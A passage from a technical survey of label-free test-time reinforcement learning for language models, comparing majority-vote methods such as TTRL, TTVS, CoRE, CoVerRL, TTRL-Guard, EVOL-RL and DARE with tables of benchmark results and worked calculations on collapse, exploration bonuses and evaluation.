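| Qwen3-4B-Base, DAPO | 46.9 | 51.0 | 58.1 | 58.4 | 60.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, DAPO | 35.0 | 36.1 | 39.0 | 38.9 | 40.7 |

The teacher helps most on DAPO, where plain voting collapses. For Qwen3-4B-Base, at least, the score in the table makes plain voting look better than it turned out to be, because it comes from before the collapse. After the collapse, the model scored 2.8% on MATH-500. Rewording alone did not prevent a collapse on DAPO.

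Part of the gain from rewording comes from having twice as many questions. When Qwen3-8B-Base trained on both forms of the MATH questions and each form kept its own vote, without cross-checking, the average was 59.8%. That accounts for about two thirds of the improvement from 58.6% to 60.3%.

The test-time results are more modest. Zhang and colleagues trained two models on the 83 AMC problems and compared the versions with plain voting:

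| | Qwen2.5-7B, pass@1 | Qwen2.5-7B, pass@64 | Qwen3-8B-Base, pass@1 | Qwen3-8B-Base, pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain vote | 44.4 | 85.5 | 51.4 | 85.5 |
| I: rewording | 45.8 | 73.5 | 53.6 | 84.3 |
| II: teacher | 41.6 | 88.0 | 49.3 | 91.6 |

Small sets rarely cause a collapse, so the teacher mainly slows the sharpening. As a result, single answers are less accurate, but the model can still produce the right answer on more problems.

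Rewording doubles the number of rollouts, and the model trains on all of them. The teacher adds eight rollouts per question, which the model does not train on. The combined version needs 32 rollouts, compared with eight for plain voting. Rewording also relies on a larger model, Qwen3-32B, to rewrite the questions. This model supplies no answers, but it must be able to reword a question without changing its meaning. With Qwen3-8B as the rewriter, the average for Qwen3-8B-Base was still 59.5%. With Qwen3-1.7B, which successfully reworded only 27% of the questions, the average fell to 56.9%, below plain voting.

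Neither version can catch a misconception about the mathematics itself. It survives a change of wording, and the teacher has it from the start.

#### Combining the two votes

A system with votes on two forms of a question can combine them instead of exchanging them. *Self-Harmony* (2025) selects the answer whose vote shares on the two forms have the highest harmonic mean, which is high only if both shares are reasonably high. Suppose one answer gets 60% of the votes on the original question and 10% on the reworded one, while another gets 30% on each. Pooling the votes would favour the first answer by 35% to 30%, but the harmonic means are 17% and 30%, so the second answer wins. This penalises answers that depend on a particular wording, but a wrong answer that is popular on both forms still wins.

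#### Variants that the model writes itself

In *TTVS*, Bai, Li and colleagues (2026) have the model write its own variants of a test question, but only when the vote share is between 0.125 and 0.875, so that it skips questions that are too easy or too hard. The method then alternates between updates that take a separate vote for each variant, as in TTRL, and updates that pool the rollouts from all variants of a question and take a single vote.

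Averaged over four benchmarks, TTVS beat TTRL by between 1.4 and 7.5 points on eight models. The largest gain was for Qwen3-4B, for which the paper also tests each kind of update separately:

| | GPQA | AMC | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTRL, 32 rollouts | 43.0 | 61.4 | 85.0 |
| TTRL, 64 rollouts | 45.0 | 65.5 | 86.9 |
| Pooled votes only | 43.9 | 62.6 | 86.4 |
| Separate votes only | 46.6 | 69.8 | 88.4 |
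| Full TTVS, 32 rollouts | 48.0 | 71.1 | 90.3 |

Only the pooled vote checks one variant against another, and on its own it improves TTRL by about one point. Separate votes on more questions add three to eight points. As with Co-rewarding, new training questions seem to matter more than the cross-check.

TTVS uses the same number of rollouts per update as TTRL, which Bai and colleagues present as equal computation. But TTVS works through the original, variant and pooled data in turn, so the total computation may not be equal. TTRL with 64 rollouts closes roughly 40% of the gap.

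The variants can also spread an error, because the prompt for writing them includes the voted answer and asks the model to preserve it. Suppose the vote on "How many positive divisors does 360 have?" goes to 18. The model might then write a variant about 180, which does have 18 divisors. Rollouts on the variant would correctly give the answer 18, and in the pooled vote they would count toward the wrong answer to the original question.

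For most models, TTVS uses no outside information. But Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B could not write usable variants until it had trained for 100 steps on examples from DeepSeek R1, a much stronger model. Its higher score on MATH-500 with TTVS (76.0%, compared with 70.7% with TTRL) therefore does not come only from training on its own answers.

### Choosing differently among the same rollouts

A vote uses only the final answers, although each rollout also contains reasoning and token probabilities. In *CoRE*, Mehrish and Vascon (2026) use all three to look for a correct answer that has lost the vote. The method links two rollouts only if they give the same answer. The strength of the link is

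(0.1 + 0.9s) × √(wᵢ wⱼ), with wᵢ = e^((cᵢ − c_max)/0.25),

where s measures how similar the wording of the two solutions is, cᵢ is the average log-probability of the tokens in rollout i, and c_max is the highest such average. Every rollout starts with the same weight. The method then repeatedly increases the weight of rollouts that have strong links to others of high weight, until nearly all the weight is on one answer. That answer becomes the pseudo-label.

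Because the starting weights are equal, a larger group has an advantage. A correct group of n rollouts beats a wrong group of m only if

(average link in the correct group) × (n − 1) > (average link in the wrong group) × (m − 1).

For eight correct rollouts to beat 24 wrong ones, their links must therefore be 23/7, or about 3.3, times as strong. Similar wording alone can't achieve this. With CoRE's text measure, s is always between 0.5 and 1, so the first factor varies only from 0.55 to 1, a ratio of at most 1.8. Confidence has to make up the rest. If the average log-probability per token is 0.31 higher in the correct group, the required ratio falls from 3.3 to about 0.95, and the eight correct rollouts can win.

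Mehrish and Vascon compared CoRE with TTRL in 42 combinations of model and benchmark, with three runs of each. On average, accuracy rose by 21.7 points with CoRE and 20.4 with TTRL. CoRE scored higher in 27 combinations, lower in 13 and the same in two. When models trained on only the level 4 problems of MATH-500, CoRE scored higher than TTRL for all seven models, by about three points on average. When they trained on all of MATH-500, CoRE scored slightly lower for six of the seven. In three runs that the paper plots, CoRE reached TTRL's final accuracy in 54% to 70% fewer steps.

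The method needs no extra rollouts, and comparing texts takes negligible compute. On 128 level 4 problems, it corrected ten wrong votes of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and changed four right ones to wrong. In most of the ten, the winning "answer" was empty or repetitive text, and weighting the votes by confidence alone fixed the label. On one problem, the correction depended on the links. Fourteen rollouts gave an angle as 35° and eight correctly gave 75°, with almost equal confidence, but the eight solutions agreed more closely in their reasoning. CoRE can't catch a fluent mistake that the model repeats confidently, because such a mistake has exactly the properties that the method selects for.

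*Beyond Majority Voting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes SCOPE, which also weights votes by confidence, measured step by step. SCOPE then splits the rollouts into subgroups that vote separately, so the model can train towards several answers to the same question. Its reported relative improvements are 13.1% on AIME 2025 and 8.1% on AMC. On a starting score of 20%, a 13.1% relative improvement would add 2.6 percentage points.

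#### Asking the model to choose

In another paper called *Beyond Majority Voting*, Wu, Tan and colleagues have the model judge the answers instead of counting votes. Their method, SR-TTRL, takes one rollout for each different answer, has the model summarise the reasoning in each rollout, and asks it to choose the most plausible solution. The comparison gives an answer with two votes out of 64 the same weight as one with 30.

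Qwen3-8B rose from 29.1% to 55.8% on AIME 2024, 9.1 points more than with TTRL. That difference is large in percentage points but amounts to fewer than three of the 30 problems. The extra computation is a summary for each candidate and one comparison, which is small next to generating dozens of full solutions unless the answers are very scattered. The comparison can use the content of a solution, which a vote ignores. But the same model writes and judges the solutions, so whatever led it to produce a faulty argument may well lead it to accept that argument too.

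### A verifier that learns from the vote

Models without special training are poor at finding their own errors, so *CoVerRL* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trains the model to judge solutions as well as write them. After an ordinary vote over 32 rollouts, the model reads some of the solutions that reached the majority answer and marks each one correct or incorrect. The question stays in training only if the model marks more than half of them correct.

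The verdicts have no answer key either, so CoVerRL rewards the model for marking solutions with the majority answer as correct and a solution with the rarest answer as incorrect. When the model marks a solution as incorrect, CoVerRL also trains it to revise that solution, again using the majority answer as the label.

This can work if most majorities are right and the wrong ones have little in common, even though the verifier learns to approve a wrong solution whenever the majority is wrong. Unrelated errors then partly cancel, much as they did in the batches that Wilson and colleagues studied, and the verifier learns general signs of sound and faulty reasoning. A mistake that recurs across many questions would not cancel, and the verifier would learn to approve it.

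Pan and colleagues trained three models on the MATH training set and tested them on MATH-500, AMC, AIME 2024 and GPQA. These are the averages:

| Model | TTRL, first answer | CoVerRL, first answer | CoVerRL, after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 33.1 | 36.9 | 38.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 30.0 | 33.2 | 35.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.1 | 43.8 | 45.8 |

The paper's headline gains of 4.7 to 5.9 points include the effect of the revision step, in which the model checks its answer and may try again. The gains on first answers are smaller but still clear, at 2.7 to 3.8 points.

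For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, label accuracy rose from 75% to 88% during training with the verifier, while under TTRL it stayed around 70%. The verifier only removes questions and never changes a label, so the rise must come from some mixture of better votes and the removal of questions with doubtful votes.

For the same model, the verifier's accuracy rose from 55.8% to 81.2% on MATH-500 and from 11.7% to 48.9% on AIME 2024. The AIME result is still poor. The trained model gets only 9.8% of AIME answers right, so a verifier that rejected every solution would be right about 90% of the time. To score 48.9% on the model's own answers, the verifier must approve at least 46% of the wrong ones. It is therefore least useful on hard questions, where the vote most needs checking.

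CoVerRL votes over 32 rollouts instead of TTRL's 64, but it also generates verdicts and several revisions of each rejected solution. All of its information still comes from the model itself.

### Several models voting

A different model is the first source in this sequence that doesn't simply repeat the original model's habits. *Wisdom of the Crowd*, by Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2025), trains four models from four developers on a joint vote. Its method, RLCCF, multiplies each model's votes by the vote share among that model's own rollouts. All four models then train towards the winning answer.

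The weighting can let one very consistent model outvote several others. Suppose four models each write 16 rollouts. Three of them give the right answer nine times each, and the fourth gives the same wrong answer all 16 times. An unweighted count favours the right answer by 27 to 16. With the weights, each of the three contributes 9 × 9/16, or about 5.1, so the wrong answer wins by 16 to 15.2. Yuan and colleagues justify the weights with a strong correlation between consistency and accuracy on MATH-500, but sharpening makes a model more consistent whether or not it is right.

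The models trained on 700 unlabelled MATH problems. These are the average scores on four mathematics benchmarks:

| | Before training | TTRL, each model alone | RLCCF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.9 | 40.3 | 40.6 |
| GLM-4-9B | 33.0 | 37.0 | 38.5 |
| InternLM3-8B-Instruct | 34.5 | 39.7 | 39.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.7 | 24.0 | 25.5 |
| All four voting | 48.7 | 48.1 | 50.9 |

Training with three other models improved each model by at most 1.5 points over training alone, which is disappointing. The results for the joint vote are more encouraging. Joint training raised its accuracy by 2.2 points, while training each model separately slightly lowered it. Even without training, the four models voting together were more accurate than any single trained model, so someone who can run all four may get most of the benefit without updating any weights.

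The paper's theoretical argument assumes that the models' biases are independent and average out to zero. The paper defends this assumption by pointing to the models' different developers, architectures and training data. The assumption is plausible for quirks of a single model, but models learn from much of the same public text and may share its common errors. If all four make the same mistake, the vote will be wrong with unusually high confidence.

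RLCCF and TTRL used the same number of samples in the experiments, but RLCCF has to load and train four models. Each model is also no longer training on its own answers alone, since a weak model partly learns from stronger ones, as in distillation.

### Programs that check the answer

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. In the Countdown puzzle, a player combines given numbers to reach a target, for example 50 from 2, 3, 7 and 8. The solution 7 × 8 − 2 × 3 takes some searching to find but only three short calculations to check.

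He and colleagues used 4,000 of these puzzles to test self-verification, in which a model writes a solution and then judges whether it reaches the target. Using these judgements as rewards raised accuracy more than using trajectory entropy, which is based on average token log-probability. Around step 200, reward accuracy dropped as the model found solutions that its own checks wrongly accepted. Reward accuracy then recovered and settled above 50%, while the number of puzzles solved kept rising. An instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B improved from just over 60% to over 80%. Self-verification worked with both of the checking prompts they tried on this model, but with only one on the base model.

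He and colleagues discuss this experiment under external rewards, but the model itself still does the checking. This is a better check than agreement because the task has become easier, although the model can still get the arithmetic wrong. The experiment didn't include a comparison with plain voting, so it doesn't show how much the check adds to a vote. The model has to make one extra short judgement per solution.

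If a program checks the answers, the loop no longer relies on the model's own judgement. He et al. describe LADDER, a system in which a program tests proposed integrals by evaluating them at sample points. If a model gives x sin x as the integral of x cos x, the program can compare the slope of x sin x with the value of x cos x at x = 1. The slope is 1.38 and the value is 0.54, so the answer is wrong, however many rollouts agree on it. The check takes almost no compute and doesn't change as the model trains.

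Most questions don't come with such a program, but the model can often write one. T3RL, which Liao and colleagues introduced in 2026, runs code to check rollouts and gives the confirmed ones more weight in the vote. In the second batch of answers to the divisor question, 18 had three votes and the correct 24 had two. A short program that tries every number from 1 to 360 would confirm 24. If a confirmed vote counted double, 24 would win by four to three. This method requires the model to generate extra text for each program, and running the programs takes time.

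Running code removes calculation errors but not errors of understanding, because the model still decides what to compute. In the restaurant problem from LMSI, one solution left out the $10 appetizer and arrived at $96. If the model makes the same omission in its program, the code will compute 4 × 20 × 1.2 and confirm $96. A check is fully independent of the model only if it comes with the task, like the target number in Countdown or tests that someone else wrote for a piece of code.

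## Protecting minority answers and limiting the update

Most of the checks in the previous section choose among answers the model has already sampled, so they can't recover a right answer that no longer appears. A batch of 64 rollouts includes the right answer 96% of the time if the model gives it with a probability of 5%, 47% of the time at 1%, and 6% of the time at 0.1%. GRPO also penalises rare answers heavily, giving an advantage of −7.9 to a single rollout that differs from the other 63.

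A system can respond by keeping rival answers among the samples or by changing the model less. Both methods leave the right answer available for a later vote or an outside check, though they don't identify it. They also slow improvement on questions where the vote was already right.

### TTRL-Guard

TTRL-Guard, a three-rule method from Lin and colleagues, protects minority answers and limits the update, each to some extent. It tracks each question's flip rate, F, over the last five steps, because a right answer can still win while F is high.

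*Reward scaling* multiplies a question's influence on the update by w = αγδ, with a minimum of 0.1:

- α = 1 − 0.5F.
- γ = 0.7 if F is above 0.3 and the current vote share is above 0.6. Otherwise γ = 1.
- δ = 0.85 if F has never been above 0.3 and the average vote share over five steps is above 0.6. Otherwise δ = 1.

A question with F = 0.4 and a vote share of 0.7 therefore gets a weight of 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Lin and colleagues apply the weight to the reward in one formula and to the question's whole loss in another. Only the second can work with GRPO, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of a question's rewards, which cancels any factor they all share.

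*Minority protection* starts when F is above 0.3. Any losing answer with at least 8 of 32 votes then earns a small reward in a separate loss, and the model trains on the mixture

(1 − β) × majority loss + β × minority loss,

where β rises with F to at most 0.3. Suppose 14 of 32 rollouts give a wrong answer, nine give the right one and the other nine are scattered. If GRPO normalises both losses, the largest β changes the right answer's combined advantage from −0.88 to −0.14 and the wrong majority's from +1.13 to +0.61. The right answer still loses ground, only more slowly. With seven votes it would get no protection, while a wrong runner-up with eight votes would.

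*Skipping* applies to questions that were once contested (F went above 0.3) and now have an average vote share above 0.5. TTRL-Guard leaves each of these questions out of an update with 70% probability, but skips at most a quarter of all questions per step. This can also save time. A training step took 29.3% less time than with TTRL for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but 3.8% more for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

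Lin and colleagues report these averages over four mathematics benchmarks, alongside SCOPE, the method that weights votes by confidence:

| Model | TTRL | Scaling only | Minority protection only | Skipping only | All three | SCOPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 24.1 | 27.1 | 27.6 | 26.8 | 29.2 | 29.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 42.3 | 44.6 | 44.1 | 43.6 | 45.5 | 42.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 57.6 | 58.6 | 59.5 | 59.0 | 59.7 | 59.5 |

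Each rule helps on its own, and together they beat TTRL for every model tested. About two thirds of the gain for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct comes from the 30 problems of AIME 2025, where accuracy rose from 15.6% to 24.1%. On MATH-500 accuracy rose by only one point, while it varied by 2.5 points when Lin and colleagues tried different flip-rate thresholds. They warn that the settings may need tuning for each dataset, which is hard to do without labels.

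The effect on individual questions looks larger. On MATH-500, the share of problems that got worse during training, including the marginal cases, fell from 60.2% to 28.0% for Llama. But as explained earlier, TTRL's per-question figures for Llama don't fit its reported accuracy, so the size of this drop is uncertain. The drop for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, from 15.8% to 5.4%, is probably the better guide.

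TTRL-Guard has little effect when a wrong answer leads from the start. F then stays at zero, so minority protection and skipping never begin. Scaling lowers the weight only to 0.85, and does so at most five times.

### How much exploration prevents collapse

Any term that keeps a model's answers varied is a form of exploration, and researchers usually set its strength by trial and error. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, Hwang and Hwang (2026) calculate the strength needed for a single question with n possible answers, each with its own adjustable logit.

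In their simplest case, the reward for an answer is the probability that another sample agrees with it. A second term, with coefficient c, pulls all the answers towards the same probability, 1/n. The logit of answer i then moves at the rate

pᵢ(pᵢ − S) + c(1/n − pᵢ), where S = Σ pⱼ².

The reward favours answers that are already common, and the second term works against it. If one answer has probability M and the others share the rest equally, the two terms balance when

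c = n/(n − 1) × M(1 − M).

With ten answers, the right-hand side is 0.1 when M is 10% and reaches its highest value, 0.278, when M is 50%. Below 0.1, the spread-out state is unstable and one answer takes over. Above 0.278, no answer can stay in the lead. In between, the result depends on where the model starts:

| Coefficient c | Leading answer starts at 20% | Leading answer starts at 40% |
|---|---|---|
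| 0.05 | ends at 95% | ends at 95% |
| 0.20 | ends at 10% | ends at 76% |
| 0.30 | ends at 10% | ends at 10% |

A smaller coefficient is therefore enough early on. Stopping a leading answer takes a coefficient of about 0.18 when the answer is at 20%, 0.27 when it is at 40%, and the full 0.278 once it has passed 50%.

The boundaries depend on the reward. With TTRL's majority vote, ten answers and 16 samples, they rise to 0.363 and 0.766. For the agreement reward estimated from 16 samples, the upper boundary is 0.243. Hwang and Hwang tested that figure on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which answered ten-option questions with a single letter. As they slowly raised the coefficient, the collapsed model's answers spread out again at the predicted value or within one evaluation of it in all four runs. That is a close match for a theory that treats each question separately.

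In this model, though, smoothing strong enough to prevent collapse gives all ten answers a probability of 10%. This protects the right answer, but it also makes a single try no better than a random guess.

### A bonus for rare answers

A gentler option adds a coefficient times −log(k/G) to the reward of an answer that gets k of G votes. Near collapse, G − 1 rollouts give the leading answer and one gives a different answer. The leading answer gets 1 point more from the vote, while the rare answer's bonus is larger by log(G − 1) times the coefficient. The rare answer therefore gets the higher total reward only if the coefficient is above 1/log(G − 1), or 0.24 for 64 rollouts.

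That holds if the system adds the bonus before GRPO normalises the rewards. If it adds the bonus afterwards, the normalisation has already enlarged the advantage of the majority, and the bonus must be larger too:

| Coefficient needed | 8 samples | 64 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus added before normalisation | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| Bonus added afterwards, answers still varied | 1.38 | 0.57 |
| Bonus added afterwards, model nearly collapsed | 1.55 | 1.95 |

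These figures are for free-form answers. With ten fixed options, a bonus added afterwards has to be about three times as large as one added before.

Hwang and Hwang checked the prediction by training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 128 MATH-500 problems with eight samples each. They counted a problem as collapsed when one answer had at least 95% of the samples. Without a bonus, 66% to 79% of the problems they counted had collapsed after 200 steps. Adding a bonus with a coefficient of 0.6 before the normalisation reduced this to less than 2%, but 62% to 77% still collapsed when the bonus was added afterwards.

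The bonus raised pass@32 from 56.1% to 71.0% but lowered pass@1 from 48.1% to 36.5%, barely above the untrained model's 35.4%. The collapsed model, trained without the bonus, would have been better for someone who needs one answer per question. When a separate scoring model chose among 32 samples, the untrained model was the most accurate at 60.3%, compared with 56.9% for the model trained with the bonus and 52.6% for the one trained without it.

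The researchers picked the problems so that the most common answer was initially wrong on half of them, which is harsher than an ordinary test set, but the result still shows a general limit. If a reward and a bonus treat all answers alike, two equally probable answers always receive the same average update. A less probable answer therefore can't overtake a more probable one, because their probabilities would first have to become equal and would then stay equal. Exploration of this kind can stop a wrong majority answer from reaching 100%, but it can't replace it with the right one. The leading answer can change only through sampling noise, the influence of other questions or a source that treats right and wrong answers differently.

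### Novelty rewards

Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, avoid much of the loss in pass@1 by ranking the vote above variety. Their method, EVOL-RL, turns the reasoning in each rollout into a vector and measures how similar the rollouts are. The raw novelty score of rollout i is

uᵢ = 1 − (0.5 × average similarity within its group + 0.5 × highest similarity to any rollout),

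where the groups are the rollouts that match the majority answer and those that don't. EVOL-RL rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1 within each group and sets the reward as follows:

- matches the majority: 0.5 + 0.5u, so between 0.5 and 1
- gives another answer: −1 + 0.5u, so between −1 and −0.5
- gives no valid answer: −1

In EVOL-RL, a rollout with the majority answer always gets a higher reward than one without it. If the majority and minority groups are the same size and their rewards are spread in the same way, the most novel minority rollout gets half the penalty of the least novel one. EVOL-RL also adds an entropy bonus and raises the upper clip limit, so that rare rollouts with high rewards can gain more probability in one update.

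These are the results for Qwen3-4B-Base, as pass@1 / pass@16:

| Trained on | Tested on | Untrained | TTRL | EVOL-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | MATH-500 | 67.4 / 89.6 | 79.3 / 83.2 | 79.8 / 93.8 |
| MATH-500 | AIME 2025 | 5.5 / 30.0 | 7.2 / 29.9 | 16.1 / 41.9 |
| AIME 2024 | AIME 2024 | 10.0 / 32.4 | 16.7 / 16.7 | 20.6 / 40.9 |
| AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | 5.5 / 30.0 | 4.6 / 18.5 | 17.1 / 42.0 |

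On AIME 2024, TTRL scores 16.7 on both pass@1 and pass@16. The model has collapsed completely, always solving five of the 30 problems and never solving the other 25. EVOL-RL raises pass@1 and more than doubles pass@16. This doesn't contradict Hwang and Hwang, because EVOL-RL always rewards majority answers more than minority answers, and variety mostly affects how the model reaches its answers.

Zhou and colleagues also measured how often at least one rollout was right when the majority answer was wrong. Between steps 40 and 105 of training on MATH-500, this rate fell from 45.1% to 38.3% with TTRL and rose from 45.3% to 55.5% with EVOL-RL, which is direct evidence that EVOL-RL preserves correct minority answers.

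It is less clear which part of the method produces the improvement. After training on MATH-500, removing the novelty reward lowered pass@16 on AIME 2024 from 43.2% to 27.0%. After training on AIME 2024, removing the entropy bonus lowered pass@1 on AIME 2025 from 17.1% to 6.6%, while removing the novelty reward lowered it only to 15.9%.

#### DARE

Du, Huang and Li (2026), in *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, reward every answer in proportion to its votes divided by its average token entropy. Their method, DARE, then adds a bonus for rare answers that the model reached with low entropy,

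α(1 − vote share)(1 − entropy),

and removes the rarest answers before calculating the final rewards.

Suppose eight rollouts give the answer 5 four times, 7 three times and 1 once, all with equal entropy. The base rewards are 0.5, 0.375 and 0.125, which GRPO turns into advantages of +0.77, −0.26 and −2.32. A plain vote would give +1, −1 and −1, so DARE penalizes the close runner-up, 7, much less. The bonus changes nothing here, because with equal entropy it only shrinks the gaps between the rewards by a common factor and shifts them all by the same amount, and GRPO removes both effects. The bonus can help a rare answer only when the answers differ in entropy.

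The experiments agree with this calculation:

| | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, AIME 2024 | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, AMC | Qwen3-1.7B, AIME 2024 | Qwen3-1.7B, AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTRL | 15.8 | 47.3 | 24.0 | 52.9 |
| Proportional reward | 16.6 | 48.0 | 24.7 | 53.8 |
| With bonus | 17.2 | 48.1 | 24.3 | 54.9 |
| With removal of rare answers | 17.5 | 49.3 | 25.6 | 54.8 |
| Full DARE | 19.8 | 50.2 | 26.3 | 55.7 |

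On its own, the bonus changes accuracy by −0.4 to +1.1 points. The full method beats TTRL in every case, by 2.3 to 4.0 points. Removing rare answers seems to contribute more than rewarding them.

### Questions with several right answers

"Name a prime number between 10 and 20" has four right answers, but a vote rewards one of them and penalises the other three. *MS-TTRL* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that frequency then serves two conflicting purposes, since common answers are more likely to be right but rare ones add variety.

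They let the model judge correctness instead. It checks each different answer eight times by working backwards from the answer to the conditions of the problem. MS-TTRL accepts an answer that passes at least seven checks and rejects one that passes four or fewer. Answers that pass five or six stay undecided until the problem comes up again. An accepted answer with n of G rollouts earns

0.9 + 0.1 × G/n,

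an undecided one earns its pass rate, and a rejected one earns nothing. With 16 rollouts, a valid answer that appears once earns 2.5 and one that appears eight times earns 1.1.

The main tests used problems with a known, complete set of solutions, such as finding every stack of blocks that fits a view from above. The models trained on unlabelled problems and were then tested on separate ones. On the block problems, Qwen3-1.7B trained with TTRL was right 99.9% of the time but found only 9.1% of the valid solutions, because it kept giving the same one. With MS-TTRL, it found 28.4%. On average over all tasks and models, the share of solutions found was 19 percentage points higher with MS-TTRL than with the better of two label-free methods. Training with MS-TTRL on the three main tasks took about 23% longer than with TTRL.

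Rewarding the top few answers instead of one doesn't solve the problem. When Zhang and colleagues rewarded the three most common answers to the block problems, accuracy fell to zero. Removing the restriction to accepted answers also reduced accuracy on a task about cause and effect, from 93.8% to 59.6%.

MS-TTRL depends on the model's own checks and never repeats a check once it has accepted or rejected an answer. So if the model accepts a rare wrong answer, MS-TTRL keeps giving that answer an extra-large reward. On a set of mathematics questions like the one about primes, MS-TTRL found 44.3% of the solutions and TTRL found 34.4%, but the untrained model found more than either.

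### KL penalties and early stopping

A KL penalty limits the update directly. In the idealised formula from earlier, a penalty of strength τ lets the odds of a rewarded answer grow by a factor of at most e^(1/τ). *DeepSeekMath* uses a coefficient of 0.04, which makes that factor e²⁵, or about 70 billion, far too large to be a useful limit. To keep an answer that starts at 40% from passing 70%, τ would have to be about 0.8. This helps explain why a coefficient of 0.005 delayed collapse by only about 40 steps in the tuning experiments of He and colleagues.

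A penalty of 0.8 would hold back right answers just as much as wrong ones. It also weakens relative to the reward as one answer takes over, which is when it is needed, because GRPO divides the rewards by their standard deviation but does not rescale the penalty. The standard deviation is 0.5 when half the rollouts agree and 0.12 when 63 of 64 do, so the penalty loses about three quarters of its relative strength. Hwang and Hwang also note that a KL penalty pulls the model towards the reference policy, not towards equal probabilities. If the original model favoured a wrong answer, the penalty pulls the model back towards that answer.

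Stopping early limits the total change without adding a term to the loss. In the earlier example, where each full step doubles the odds of a wrong answer, eight samples would include the right answer 90% of the time after one step and 34% of the time after four. Stopping early therefore makes it more likely that an outside check can find the right answer among the samples, although the wrong answer is still more common.

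Choosing when to stop training is hard without labels. None of the methods in this section stops a whole run automatically. The closest is TTRL-Guard's skipping rule, which pauses single questions. A simple rule that stops training when entropy falls could also end a good run too early. In EVOL-RL's experiments, entropy and response length first fell much as they did with TTRL, then recovered along with accuracy on AIME 2025. Stopping at the initial fall would have missed most of the improvement. It is safer to decide using a small set of questions with known answers, like the one Shafayat and colleagues set aside.

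### Training 100,000 parameters

Another way to limit the update is to train very few of the model's parameters. Vakada, Li and Ji (2026), in *Label-Free Steering*, freeze all the original weights of a seven-billion-parameter model and add one trainable vector b to each of its 28 layers:

output = W₂ σ(W₁h) + b,

where h is the input to that part of the layer, W₁ and W₂ are frozen weights and σ is a fixed function. Each vector has 3,584 numbers, so the model has 100,352 trainable parameters, and b shifts the layer's output by the same amount whatever the input. The rewards come from the usual majority vote, with GRPO as the optimiser.

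Vakada and colleagues trained and tested two models on MATH-500:

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, single answer | 45.9 | 56.0 |
| Untrained, majority vote | 73.4 | 65.5 |
| Bias vectors, voted labels | 76.7 | 79.5 |
| Bias vectors, true answers | 75.5 | 77.3 |
| All weights, voted labels | 77.0 | 83.8 |
| All weights, true answers | 87.9 | 85.1 |

With voted labels, training only the tiny set of parameters comes within 0.3 points of full training for one model and 4.3 for the other. It takes less than 5 GPU-hours per run instead of about 80.

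On a batch of 64 problems, Vakada and colleagues found that about 80% of the labels from 64 votes were right. Replacing voted labels with true answers still brought no benefit when only the bias vectors could change, but it added 10.9 points for Qwen2.5-7B with full training. Full training can fit the answers to individual test problems, while the bias vectors apparently can't do this well and mostly change the model's general behaviour. In support of this reading, the vectors raised Qwen2.5-7B from 46.3% to 70.9% on 4,500 MATH problems outside the training set, with no further training.

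If so, bias-only training should also make it harder for the model to learn wrong answers to particular questions. That is plausible but untested, because the experiments don't track which MATH-500 answers got worse. They do track changes on LogicVista, a set of 448 reasoning questions about images, where 77 answers changed from wrong to right and 47 from right to wrong. On another image benchmark, MathVista, the model learned to answer 0 to all 49 questions about the difference between people's ages, even though only 100,000 parameters were trained.

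Training only a few parameters can still change a model's behaviour a lot, since these vectors moved accuracy by more than 20 points. The number of parameters doesn't determine how well a model learns, either. With the same number, LoRA, a common method that adds small trainable matrices to frozen weights, reached only 69.3% on MATH-500 for Qwen2.5-7B, less than voting without training. When Vakada and colleagues trained the bias vector of one layer at a time, ranking nine layers by accuracy gave nearly the same order as ranking them by how much of the full gradient each vector could use (a rank correlation of 0.92).

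## Judging whether the adapted model is better

A model's score can rise after training for reasons largely unrelated to the votes it trained on. The model may have scored badly before training because of its prompt or a limit on response length, or its earlier training data may have included the test questions and their answers. A reward unrelated to the right answers might also have raised the score by as much. A fair evaluation needs comparisons that separate these causes.

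### What to compare the model with

The unadapted model also needs to be tested properly. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked the figures in seven widely read papers on reinforcement learning for language models against official and standardised results. Most of the papers greatly understated the starting model's accuracy, and in several cases the trained model did worse than the untrained one under a correct evaluation. Better prompts, answer parsing, sampling temperatures and token limits can produce gains like those the papers reported, without any training. However, some of the official scores came from prompts with worked examples, which slightly favours the untrained models.

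The original model's majority vote is harder to beat than its single answers, but the comparison should give both models the same amount of computation. Zuo and colleagues compare the trained model's single answers with the original model's majority vote over 64 responses. Training on AIME 2024 took 5,120 responses per problem, so the original model could have voted over that many, but this would hardly help because the vote settles on the model's most common answer well before then. Longer responses or one of the outside checks described earlier would be a better use of the same computation.

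A vote over 64 responses needs 63 more responses per question than a single answer. Using the trained model's single answers instead of voting would therefore save as many responses as training used, 153,600, after about 2,400 further questions. This estimate leaves out the compute for the weight updates and assumes that the trained model's single answers to those questions are as good as a vote.

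Training on the true answers to the same questions shows how much the label errors reduce the gain. Training on random rewards instead shows how much of the gain does not depend on the labels, but few papers on the voting loop include this control.

Accuracy on the training questions is a fair measure for someone who only wants those answers, because the loop never uses the answer key. Testing whether the model has become better at mathematics requires held-out questions.

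The test also needs enough questions to distinguish improvement from chance. AIME 2024 has 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 points. If eight answers change from wrong to right and none get worse, chance alone would produce a split this uneven less than 1% of the time. If three improve and one gets worse, the score rises by 6.7 points, but chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven more than half the time.

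### What an average can hide

Suppose a model trains on ten questions with these results:

| Number of questions | Correct responses before | Correct responses after | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60% | 100% | right before and after |
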